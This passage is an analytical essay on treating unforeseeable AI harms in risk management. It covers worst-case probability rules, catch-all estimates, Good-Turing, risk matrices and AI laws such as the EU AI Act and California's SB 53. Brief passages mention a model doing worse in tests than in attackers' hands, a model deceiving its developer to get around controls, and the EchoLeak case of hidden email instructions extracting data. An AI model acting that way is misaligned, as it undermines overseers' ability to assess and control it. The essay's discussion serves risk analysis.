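The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler took the opposite course in 1989 and built a theory in which Ellsberg's pattern is reasonable. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities instead of one. She works out each option's expected result under every probability in the set and picks the option whose worst expected result is best. In the urn, the worst chances of winning are 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so she picks A over B and D over C.

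The security team put the yearly chance of the hospital attack between one in a thousand and one in twenty. Under the worst-case rule, the company would pay for protection as if the chance were one in twenty. Suppose an outside investor, who loses nothing in an attack, uses the same range and rule to price a contract that pays a dollar if the attack happens. The investor would pay at most a tenth of a cent, as if the chance were one in a thousand. The company and the investor have the same information and follow the same rule, but a different probability fits each choice.

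Soares denies that the rule provides the caution that attracts people to it. In his example, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B:

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average: win $3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average: win $5) | Win $10 |

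Someone who applies the rule to dollar amounts finds that the worst average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so she opens A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. The rule protects her against not knowing which box she has, but not against the high chance of losing money when she opens the drawer.

The warning is good, but the recklessness comes from judging by average dollars. A risk-neutral Bayesian who knew she had Box 1 would also open drawer A. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory lets people give large losses extra weight, and someone who did so would open drawer B.

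Soares thinks that giving extra weight to large losses is all the caution anyone needs. He would rather have $100 for certain than a gamble with a 99.9% chance of winning $101 and a 0.1% chance of losing $898. The gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but for him the small risk of losing $898 outweighs the likely extra dollar. An ordinary Bayesian can reason this way by measuring outcomes in utility (how good or bad they are for the person) instead of money. A company could likewise pay more to avoid a disaster that would close it, without raising its estimate of the disaster's probability.

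So the worst-case rule is a workable alternative to single probabilities for grey swans, at least where the decision-maker has reasons for the ends of the range. Without such reasons, the range can stretch from 0% to 100%. Soares imagines a tennis match that has already been played between two people of very unequal skill, and you don't know which of them was better. If your range for each player is 0% to 100%, under the rule you would refuse a bet at billion-to-one odds on the player of your choice. Tossing a coin to pick the player would solve this, as it does in the urn example, but a company that fears an AI disaster has no matching pair of bets to pick from. Like maximin, neither version of the rule covers a harm that isn't on the list.

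### Probabilities for events without precedent

In the blog essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to events that have never happened, such as people landing on Mars before 2050 or AI destroying humanity this century. He first argues that probabilities communicate more precisely than words. An engineer who calls a Mars landing "unlikely" might mean 25% or 5%, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Saying "unlikely" hides this difference without making the judgement any better founded.

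He also argues that a probability doesn't have to express how much the person giving it knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process with results arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The chance of heads is 50% in each case, although the evidence differs greatly. People can ask separately how much evidence there is.

Bayesians can also represent the evidence, by how far a probability should move when new evidence arrives. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads is still 50% after ten heads in a row. If the coin is equally likely to be weighted 60% towards heads or 60% towards tails, the chance rises from 50% to 59.7%. The company's 2% for wrong answers is like the fair coin's 50%, since it would hardly move after another hundred answers, while its 1% for the hospital attack could jump after a single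 news report. On this account, white and grey swans differ in how far new evidence would move the probability, which is a difference of degree.

Alexander responds to the complaint that AI is too poorly understood for anyone to assign a probability to its destroying the world. He writes that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50%, but that nobody is in that position. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to choose a low number, though AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so the number should be higher than it would be for that. He thinks a number expresses the resulting judgment better than a vague word does.

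The claim about 50% is doubtful. It works for the unknown process because the labels are arbitrary, which leaves no reason to think either outcome more likely. "AI destroys humanity" and "AI does not" aren't interchangeable. If the list had three entries (extinction, lasting damage and neither), the same reasoning would give extinction a starting probability of one third. But the rest of Alexander's argument holds without the 50%. He also points to forecasters whose figures for one-off political events have proved accurate, which is evidence about those forecasters and those events.

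### A catch-all for unlisted harms

All these methods need a list, so Bayesians deal with black swans by adding a catch-all entry to it. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability of this entry on how often unlisted events have surprised the decision-maker before. For example, if the company looked at 50 serious AI incidents at similar firms and found that those firms' lists had missed 6 of them, it might start with a 12% chance that its next serious incident will be unlisted.

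The catch-all also needs a value, and that value can reverse a decision. Steele and Stefánsson's example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a policy-maker expects a benefit of 10 units from the outcomes she can describe. She gives the catch-all a 5% probability and a value of −300 units, because past surprises from large technologies have often been bad. The plan's expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300, or −5.5. She would turn it down, even if it did better than the alternative in every outcome on her list.

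People disagree about whether anyone can give such an entry a sensible number. Grossi objected that nobody knows how many possibilities it stands for. A Bayesian can answer that familiar entries have the same problem. In Steele and Stefánsson's example of choosing whether to cycle or drive to work, one entry is "some unusual road incident", which covers anything from a collision to a flock of swooping magpies. Nobody counts these possibilities before judging how likely such an incident is. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that a catch-all differs from ordinary entries in how abstract it is, a difference "of degree rather than kind".

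The answer works when a record exists for the group as a whole. Such records exist for road accidents and, to some extent, for incidents that companies failed to list, but not for unlisted ways for humanity to survive powerful AI, which were Grossi's subject.

Steele and Stefánsson object to some catch-alls for a different reason. To have a single entry covering every possibility she hasn't thought of, a person would need to grasp the full set of possibilities, which she can't do. They accept only a more modest entry, for possibilities she suspects she has left out. Someone who suspects nothing has no such entry, so they don't think a catch-all can describe unawareness in general. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), the philosopher de Canson defends the standard Bayesian approach against the charge that it depends on defective catch-alls, and treats becoming aware of something as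 learning to make finer distinctions.

### The Good-Turing estimate

There is also a way to estimate from records how often new kinds of event will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. It says that

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

If the company has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 40 kinds of incident have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4%.

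To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 incidents at random. There is a 4% chance that its kind is missing from the other 999, because 40 of the 1,000 incidents are the only ones of their kind. If incidents are independent and the mix of kinds stays the same, the next incident has almost the same chance of being of a kind missing from the 1,000. About 4 of the next 100 incidents should therefore be of kinds the company has never recorded.

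This is an estimate of something nobody has described, which the argument for a difference in kind seems to rule out. But a new kind of incident need not be a black swan. Most will probably be trivial, and some, like the hospital attack, will already be on the security team's list even though the records contain no examples.

The estimate also doesn't include how bad a new kind of incident will be. Suppose the 40 one-off incidents cost $5,000 each on average. The company might multiply that by 4% and set aside $200 per incident for new kinds. If one in 10,000 new-kind incidents costs $1 billion, the right figure is about $4,200, but there is a 99.6% chance that none of the 40 on record was one of these billion-dollar incidents.

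The method also assumes that the process stays the same. If the next version of the assistant can move customers' money, its incidents will come from a different mix than the old ones, and 4% may be far too low. The estimate depends on how the company sorts its incidents, too. It is 0% if the company files them all as "errors", because no kind then appears just once, and 100% if it describes each in enough detail to make it unique.

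### When somebody discovers a new outcome

Ordinary Bayesian learning moves probability around a fixed list of possible outcomes. Discovering a black swan adds an outcome to the list, and Bayes's theorem alone gives no rule for that. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), proposes a rule in which the new outcome takes probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had. Its example is Columbus, who could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent.

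Suppose the team thinks the next serious loss has a 50% chance of coming from bad advice, 30% from a data leak and 20% from a cyberattack. It then discovers another possible cause and gives it a 10% chance. The original probabilities each shrink by a tenth, to 45%, 27% and 18%, so bad advice is still two and a half times as likely as a cyberattack. The rule doesn't determine the 10%, however. Teitelbaum and a co-author, who work with this model, note that it does not fully determine the new probabilities.

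The proportional rule can also give the wrong answer about the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson quote an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and lion 50% each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 10%, the proportional rule reduces heads and lion to 45% each. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 50% and only lion should fall, to 40%.

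A discovery can also be evidence about outcomes already on the list. If the team learns that text hidden in a web page can take control of the assistant, it should probably raise the probability of data leaks relative to that of bad advice. From cases like these, Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule of rationality for revising beliefs after such a discovery, and that "more or less anything goes". Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, likewise finds that the response to a discovery is much less constrained than the response to ordinary evidence. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks philosophers need a theory of how the list changes before they can give a rule for the probabilities.

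Someone who expects to discover something has less freedom in choosing probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson examine a principle they call Awareness Reflection. Under this principle, if the only change you expect is to become aware of more possibilities, your probability now should equal the average of those you expect to have later. Suppose the team gives unlisted harms 3% but expects to give them 6%, on average, once it knows what they are. It should give them 6% already, or a bookmaker who knew its expectations could profit from the difference. This keeps the catch-all probability consistent with what the team expects to believe later, but those expectations may be wrong too.

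### Whether the number carries information

A decision-maker can therefore always assign a probability, even to a harm she can't describe. That probability is informative only if events she calls 5% likely happen more often than those she calls 0.1% likely, and checking her probabilities for coherence can't show whether they do.

Experience is also slow to show which estimate is better for a single rare event. If one adviser puts the annual chance of the hospital attack at 0.1% and another at 5%, and the company starts out trusting them equally, it takes 60 years without an attack to make the first figure 20 times as credible as the second. By then the assistant they assessed will have been replaced many times.

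## The view that existing risk management is enough, and what compliance covers

Many risk managers think the company with the AI assistant doesn't need to settle the argument about degree and kind. They believe most AI failures are of a kind that firms have managed for decades, and do damage because firms underestimate them. Terisa Roberts of SAS, which sells AI governance software, makes this case in an article whose title describes AI's risks as a flock of grey swans. She lists misbehaving chatbots, fictitious reports and unfair treatment of some groups, and traces them to "well-known but underestimated risks" in ethics, data security and law. She recommends standard remedies, such as board oversight, audit trails, and monitoring for drift, which is a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change.

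Roberts uses "grey swan" loosely, since a chatbot's everyday errors are white swans. She gives no evidence of how much of AI's harm has familiar causes, and her employer profits when firms buy governance software. Still, her description fits the company fairly well, since its security team's list includes both wrong answers and help for criminals. Whether standard methods are enough depends on how well they handle the rare entries on that list, and on whether the team learns of missing harms early enough to add them.

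### The compliance process

Compliance-oriented risk management means listing hazards, rating them, applying controls and documenting the result to satisfy a law or standard.

| Step | Wrong answers (white) | Attack on a hospital chain (grey) | Unlisted harm (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards | Listed | Listed | Missing |
| Rate likelihood and severity | 2% of answers, $1 each | 0.1% to 5% a year, perhaps $2 billion | No rating |
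| Compare with a threshold | Error limit | Limit on what the model can do in tests | Nothing to compare |
| Apply controls | Corrections, human review | Refusals, identity checks, restricted access | Only controls meant for other hazards |
| Document | Error log, audit report | Scenario, test results, reasons for release | No entry |
| Monitor | Daily sample of answers | Signs of misuse | May turn up in complaints or logs |

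A control that the company adopted for another reason, such as a cap on how much the assistant can refund, might also limit the unlisted harm, but nobody has checked whether it would.

The team does not have to write its list from scratch. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman work at Credo AI, another vendor of governance software. In *The Unified Control Framework* (2025), they merge three published lists into about 50 risk scenarios and match these to 42 controls. One control can serve several purposes. For example, documenting how a system works helps a firm comply with both EU and Colorado law and makes users less likely to rely on the system too much.

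They also aim for a list that is "collectively exhaustive", meaning that it covers every possibility. Merging lists helps, because academic lists often left out a firm's dependence on its suppliers and industry lists had little on effects on society. But comparing three lists can't reveal a harm that is missing from all of them, and fifty entries can cover everything only if some are too broad to guide testing.

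### Error limits and audits for white swans

The process works best for wrong answers. Suppose the company tolerates an error rate of up to 2.5% and checks a random sample of 10,000 answers each day. While the true rate stays at 2%, the sample's error rate will exceed the limit by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand. If a faulty update raises the true rate to 3%, the sample's error rate will exceed the limit on more than 99 days in 100, so the company will almost always detect the problem within a day.

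An average can hide a serious problem, though. If one question in a thousand is about medicine doses, and the assistant gets half of those wrong, those errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. To catch this, an auditor would have to think of dosage questions first and then sample them separately.

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, gives a similar example about privacy. A firm removes the names from a dataset of five people and accepts at most a 40% chance that someone could identify any one of them. Sara is one of four people aged 20, so her age alone gives a 25% chance of identifying her (Enríquez puts it at 20%). Her gender and taste in music together match only two people, which raises the chance to 50%, above the limit. Peter is the only 51-year-old, so his age is enough to identify him. The measurements are exact, but whether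 Sara's data pass depends on which combinations the auditor tries.

Enríquez thinks data scientists have long managed risk well by measuring it, and that consultants and untrained risk managers are turning the work into a "checklist placebo". He therefore sides with those who think existing methods are enough, provided firms use the quantitative ones. If he is right about how most firms behave, that condition would be hard for most of them to meet.

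### Scenarios and capability thresholds for grey swans

The company can't count attacks on hospital chains, so it has to estimate their likelihood some other way. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, recommends the methods used in nuclear power and aviation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as the joint task of building scenarios that trace each causal step from a hazard to the harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is.

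For the hospital attack, the team might reason as follows:

- Criminals try to use the assistant for such an attack 20 times a year.
- In 10% of attempts, they get past its safeguards and receive real help.
- In 10% of those cases, they break into a hospital's network.
- In 5% of those break-ins, the attack spreads and shuts down the whole chain.

Multiplying these gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one successful attack every hundred years on average.

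The estimate of 0.01 attacks a year is less precise than it looks. If each of the three percentages could be half or double the team's guess, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.00125 to 0.08. The top of that range is 64 times the bottom, whereas the top of the team's original range, 0.1% to 5%, was 50 times the bottom. Breaking the attack into steps has therefore not narrowed the estimate, but it helps the team see what to investigate and what each control achieves. If tests show that criminals get past the safeguards in only 2% of attempts, the estimate falls from 0.01 to 0.002, and it would fall by the same factor of five whatever the other numbers were.

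The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose the two attempts a year that get past the safeguards come from skilled gangs who can always break into a hospital. The average break-in success rate across all 20 attempts could still be 10%, but the estimate would be 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1, or one attack every ten years. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

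Companies also use capability thresholds, which replace the probability of an attack with something they can test before release. The company might decide that if a version of the assistant can break into a simulated hospital network unaided, it will release that version only to vetted customers. The threshold works as a warning even if nobody knows how many criminals would try. But capability is only one input to risk, and Touzet and colleagues point out that test scores leave out who the attackers are, which targets they choose and how the harm would follow. A model might also do worse in a test than it could in an attacker's hands, because the testers lack skill or the model behaves differently when tested.

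Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the "dramatic safety gains" in nuclear power and aviation. Better designs, training and regulation contributed too, so the record doesn't show how much modelling would achieve alone. Their survey of nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines finds that all five sectors combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are easier to give for a reactor than for an AI model, because engineers specified the reactor's parts and know what each is for. Developers train an AI model by fitting billions of numbers to data, so they have no comparable design from which to predict its behaviour. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into provably safe AI systems. They also call current AI risk modelling fragmented, so their support for established methods doesn't mean they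 think AI firms already apply them properly.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Many firms with too little data for a model rate risks in words such as "unlikely" and "severe". Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, defends qualitative judgement against what he calls the false certainty of numbers, because the main risks of AI concern contested matters such as fairness. He reviewed more than 35 sets of AI principles, found that nearly a third treated risk as central, and concluded that none adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty.

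The usual compromise is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. It is a crude version of expected loss, which can be the same for a risk the firm would survive and one that could destroy it. For example, a 50% yearly chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $500 million both have an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If the company sets aside that amount each year for each risk, it will have put away $5 million per risk after ten years. The smaller loss can't have cost more than $10 million by then, so the worst shortfall is $5 million. The larger loss has about a 1% chance of having happened, but if it has, the fund would cover at most a hundredth of it.

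Turning the numbers into scores makes the comparison worse. Suppose the company multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score on this scale:

| Score | Yearly chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $100,000 to $2 million |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | $2 million to $20 million |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | $20 million to $200 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over $200 million |

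The $1 million loss scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the $500 million loss scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the loss that could close the company gets the lower priority. The larger loss would still score 5 if its yearly chance were 0.9%, even though its expected loss would then be $4.5 million a year, nine times that of the smaller one.

The risk analyst Louis Cox, whose 2008 paper Enríquez cites, describes a minimum standard he calls weak consistency. It requires every risk in a matrix's top category to be quantitatively larger than every risk in its bottom category. If the company colours scores of 8 and above red and scores of 5 and below green, its matrix fails this standard.

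The hospital attack scores 5 if its yearly chance is 0.1% and 10 if its yearly chance is 5%, so whether it ranks below or above the $1 million loss depends on a guess about its probability. The top severity band also has no upper limit, so an attack that cost $200 billion would score the same as one that cost $500 million. This is a serious fault when losses are fat-tailed.

These faults are in how a firm rates risks, and it can correct them without abandoning risk management. It could require controls for any loss larger than its reserves, however unlikely, much as nuclear regulators require protection against certain accidents regardless of their odds. But this rule would still cover only the losses the firm has listed.

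### How far the rules reach past the foreseeable

Most legal duties concern harms that somebody could have foreseen. The legal dates in this table come from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Words that set its scope |
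|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law, but applies only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, published July 2025 | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | "a foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same definition of catastrophic risk as California's |
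| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, published January 2023 | "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" |
| ISO 31000 | Voluntary, current edition 2018 | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that firms use in hiring or education, so it would not cover an ordinary customer-service assistant. The current text, as amended in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 9*), requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Providers must also use data they gather once the system is on the market to evaluate "other risks possibly arising".

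That last duty covers risks beyond the original list. However, the provider must adopt measures only against known and foreseeable risks. Read literally, this means the provider must evaluate a surprise that turns up in the data but need not act on it. Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process", so the better reading is that the surprise becomes a known risk as soon as the provider finds it, and the provider must address it in the next round. On either reading, the provider has no duty to prepare for the surprise before it appears.

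A separate part of the EU AI Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply with it by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its drafters assumed that this part of the Act would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The company with the assistant would be one of them only if it had built such a model itself.

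The Code's safety chapter resembles the process above but is more exacting. Providers must always consider four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also list other possible risks to health, safety, security, rights and society. They write scenarios and estimate probability and severity, for which the Code allows a matrix. For each of the four risks, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and later improvements in the model.

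To help find risks missing from its list, the Code also requires model testing to include open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours", among other things. This is a real attempt to turn black swans grey, but testers can only find what the model does during testing. An unexpected harm that depends on millions of users, or on other companies' systems, may never appear in a laboratory.

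The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting saw a related gap at the regulator, the EU's AI Office. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit.

**California and New York.** California's law applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the computing power used in training. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a high bar for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model must do one of these things:

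- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

So the definition can exclude even a harm that everyone foresees. The $2 billion hospital attack may not qualify, because criminals would be directing the company's assistant. A disaster that happened in a way the definition doesn't list would not qualify either, however many people it killed.

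The list is also hard to extend, because adding a new kind of catastrophe would require new legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update three definitions in the law, but these only concern which models and developers the law covers.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's and requires identical safety frameworks. In its statement of intent, in the text from the New York State Senate, the legislature also expects developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York does have an easier way to notice gaps. From 2028, its new oversight office will publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible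 Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the most extensive written provisions for unforeseen risks. It calls for regular tracking of unanticipated risks, a record of risks that nobody can measure, and procedures to respond to and recover from "a previously unknown risk when it is identified". These provisions are voluntary, and general enough that a firm could meet the last one with either a list of people to call or a rehearsed plan for shutting the assistant down.

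These provisions also answer part of an objection from Brown (2023), in *AI Risk*. Brown, a former chief risk officer of the hedge fund AQR, accuses NIST of the "ludic fallacy", Taleb's name for treating real life like a game with known odds. He argues that if data and theory were good enough for reliable estimates, black swans would not exist. NIST defines risk by probability and consequence, so the criticism is fair for grey swans whose ratings are guesswork. But NIST does not assume that every risk can have a number. Brown's argument is stronger when he says that official guidance neglects simple precautions, such as a manual override that the AI can't control. An override could stop a harm that nobody had listed, if someone noticed it in time.

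ISO 31000 is a general guide to risk management that defines risk broadly enough to include any surprise. Touzet and colleagues consider it less relevant to advanced AI because it is about an organisation's own objectives. If the hospital attack cost the company $50 million in lawsuits and cost patients and hospitals $1.95 billion, a process based on the company's objectives could rate it as a $50 million loss.

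ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that approach to AI. Under one clause, which Enríquez quotes, organisations should identify AI risks, quantify or describe them, and rank them against their own criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, and companies can be certified as meeting them. A certificate shows that a firm has a process for listing risks, but it is little evidence of how good the list is. Eisenberg and colleagues find ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework useful starting points but too general for managing the risks of a particular use.

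### OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns

AI developers also write their own frameworks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, had an element called "Seeking out unknown-unknowns". The company promised to keep running a process to identify and analyse "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk" as they emerged. This was a commitment to look for black swans, but the framework did not specify how the search would work or how anyone could tell whether it was succeeding.

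The second version, from April 2025, dropped the search for unlisted harms as a separate element. OpenAI now sorts named capabilities into those it tracks closely and those it only researches. To be tracked, a capability must meet five criteria, including that somebody can identify a causal path from it to severe harm and that OpenAI can measure it. Both are sensible conditions for a testing programme, but no unlisted harm can meet them. A new risk can still enter through OpenAI's general risk assessment, which draws on its own research and on outside experts. That search is now part of the general assessment, where people must divide their attention between it and the risks they can already describe.

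### Hazards that nobody can enumerate

Some critics think better frameworks would not help. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Howell (2024) argues that risk management assumes a knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. She writes that such systems are built for "infinite variety" and that people will use them in societies that are themselves poorly understood. In her view, rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She would put more effort into redress after harm occurs, including through insurance.

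Her point about prevention is correct for unlisted harms, at least where no existing control happens to cover them. But an endless variety of outputs doesn't imply an endless variety of harms. Even if the assistant never gives the same wrong answer twice, the company can still count the wrong answers and budget for them. Redress also has limits, because it suits a customer who loses $100 much better than a patient who dies, and because a bankrupt company can't pay.

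Yee-Sobraques (2026), in *The Infinite Surface*, makes a similar argument about security. She writes that AI creates "non-enumerable" attack surfaces, meaning that nobody can list all the ways in. Her evidence is five cases from recent years:

- An employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.
- Thieves altered what staff of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit saw on their screens when approving a transfer.
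- A Russian network published millions of propaganda articles that could end up in the training data of AI models.
- A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, known as EchoLeak, let hidden instructions in an email extract a company's data.
- A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to do 80% to 90% of the work of spying on about 30 organisations.

Her conclusion that no single control would have covered more than one of these seems too strong. The Hong Kong employee and the Bybit staff both approved a transfer because of what they saw on a screen, so a rule requiring them to confirm large transfers through a separate channel might have stopped both. Bybit is also an odd example. Nothing in her account of the theft involves AI, and she cites it earlier as a theft with a traceable entry point, the kind she thinks risk management can handle.

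The argument also doesn't separate the ways an attacker can get in from the kinds of harm that can result. A security team can list the loss of customers' data as a harm, and limit how much the assistant can read, even though it can't list every way an attacker might extract that data. Yee-Sobraques in fact recommends something similar. She wants firms to map what each AI tool can reach, test its connections to other systems, and measure how many seconds they take to contain an attack. An ordinary compliance process could include all of these as controls.

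Her stronger point is about speed. In the Bybit case, the thieves had finished and removed their code within minutes, so reviewing the list once a year, or even once a day, would have been too slow.

### What monitoring and incident reports can catch

Defenders of existing methods reply that a list of harms doesn't have to be complete at the start. If firms watch their systems after release and report what goes wrong, harms missing from the list are soon added.

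How well this works depends on the harm. Suppose the assistant has an unlisted fault that affects ten of its million daily answers and costs a customer $1,000 each time. Reviewers check 1% of answers, so they have about an even chance of seeing at least one case within a week. By then, about 70 cases will have cost customers about $70,000. If reviewers recognise the fault as something new, the company can fix it for a modest price. If the unlisted harm is instead a single event that costs $1 billion, reviewers have nothing to find until it happens.

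Reports of near misses can help with single large events. The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not, and providers who follow the Code must consider near misses when compiling their lists. This works if disasters tend to have small forerunners. Someone must also recognize that a minor event could have been a major one, which is harder when nobody has thought of that kind of major event.

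Incident reporting may mainly benefit other firms. If they hear about an event that surprised one developer, they can add it to their own lists of risks within weeks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that between 70% and 91% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce systemic risk. However, they were giving opinions on a measure that few AI developers had yet had to carry out.

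The EU Code requires the more informative reports. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, its provider must file a first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These categories describe the damage rather than its cause, so they can include harms that nobody foresaw. Later reports must trace the chain of events and its root causes.

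California's duty is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers only four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm;
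- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

An AI failure that wiped out $5 billion of savings without injuring anyone might fit none of them, in which case the developer would not have to report it.

Other developers may also learn about incidents slowly. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can pass them to other agencies, but other developers are guaranteed only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. An incident in February 2027 might not appear in a summary until 2028, and that summary might omit the details another company's security team would need to recognise the same fault in its own assistant.

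## The view that most black swans can be turned grey

Incident reports add a harm to a company's list after it has hurt somebody, but some researchers think companies and governments could list most such harms beforehand. They reason that a harm is "black" only relative to an observer. When the security team at the company with the AI assistant writes down a harm that nobody there had considered, the harm turns grey because the team can now test for it, watch for signs of it and guess at its odds, even though it is as likely and as severe as before. If most black swans come from failures of imagination or attention, organisations that work to improve both should encounter fewer of them.

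Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) write about possibilities that "do not even enter the imagination", so nobody judges them likely or unlikely. How easily an organisation can find such a possibility depends partly on whether anyone else has thought of it.

### Unknown to everyone, unknown to the analyst, or dismissed

Terje Aven is a professor of risk at the University of Stavanger in Norway. His *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge or beliefs. Such an event may be unknown to everyone, unknown to the analyst but known to others, or known to the analyst but dismissed as too unlikely to matter. Aven also contributed to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), which illustrates the last two kinds with a container that people drink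 water from every day until one day it holds poison.

| Type | Example | What might reveal it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to everyone | A new type of virus | Research and experiments |
| Unknown to the analyst | Specialists know of a toxic liquid that the analysts overlook | Asking the specialists |
| Known but dismissed | The analysts rule out a liquid on physical grounds, and it turns up anyway | Checking the grounds for ruling it out |

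Aven uses "black swan" loosely when he includes dismissed events. Analysts who rule out a liquid have thought of it, so it was already a grey swan. The company's team might dismiss theft through the assistant because the assistant can't move money. If the next version can move money, that reason no longer holds, and the team is more likely to notice if it wrote the reason down. According to the Norwegian report, analysts pay too little attention to the risk that an assumption fails.

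The case for turning black swans grey is strongest for events that other people already know about, since a phone call may be enough. Events unknown to everyone are harder to turn grey, but experiments can sometimes reveal them. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they used too little gas. Nobody knew the belief was wrong until later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open.

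According to the Norwegian report, events unknown to everyone are less likely in an industry with strong knowledge and long experience, such as oil. This is less reassuring for AI, because a company may replace the model behind its assistant within a year, and experience with the old model only partly applies to the new one.

### The black swan as an excuse

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering at Stanford, thinks people use the term "black swan" too readily. In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012), she objects that industry and government have used "black swan" and "perfect storm" (a rare combination of familiar events) as excuses to wait for an accident before acting. According to Stanford's account of her work, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk* (2012), she considers truly unimaginable events extremely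 rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. The Society of Actuaries (2013) likewise separates true black swans from large, rare events that better forecasting might predict.

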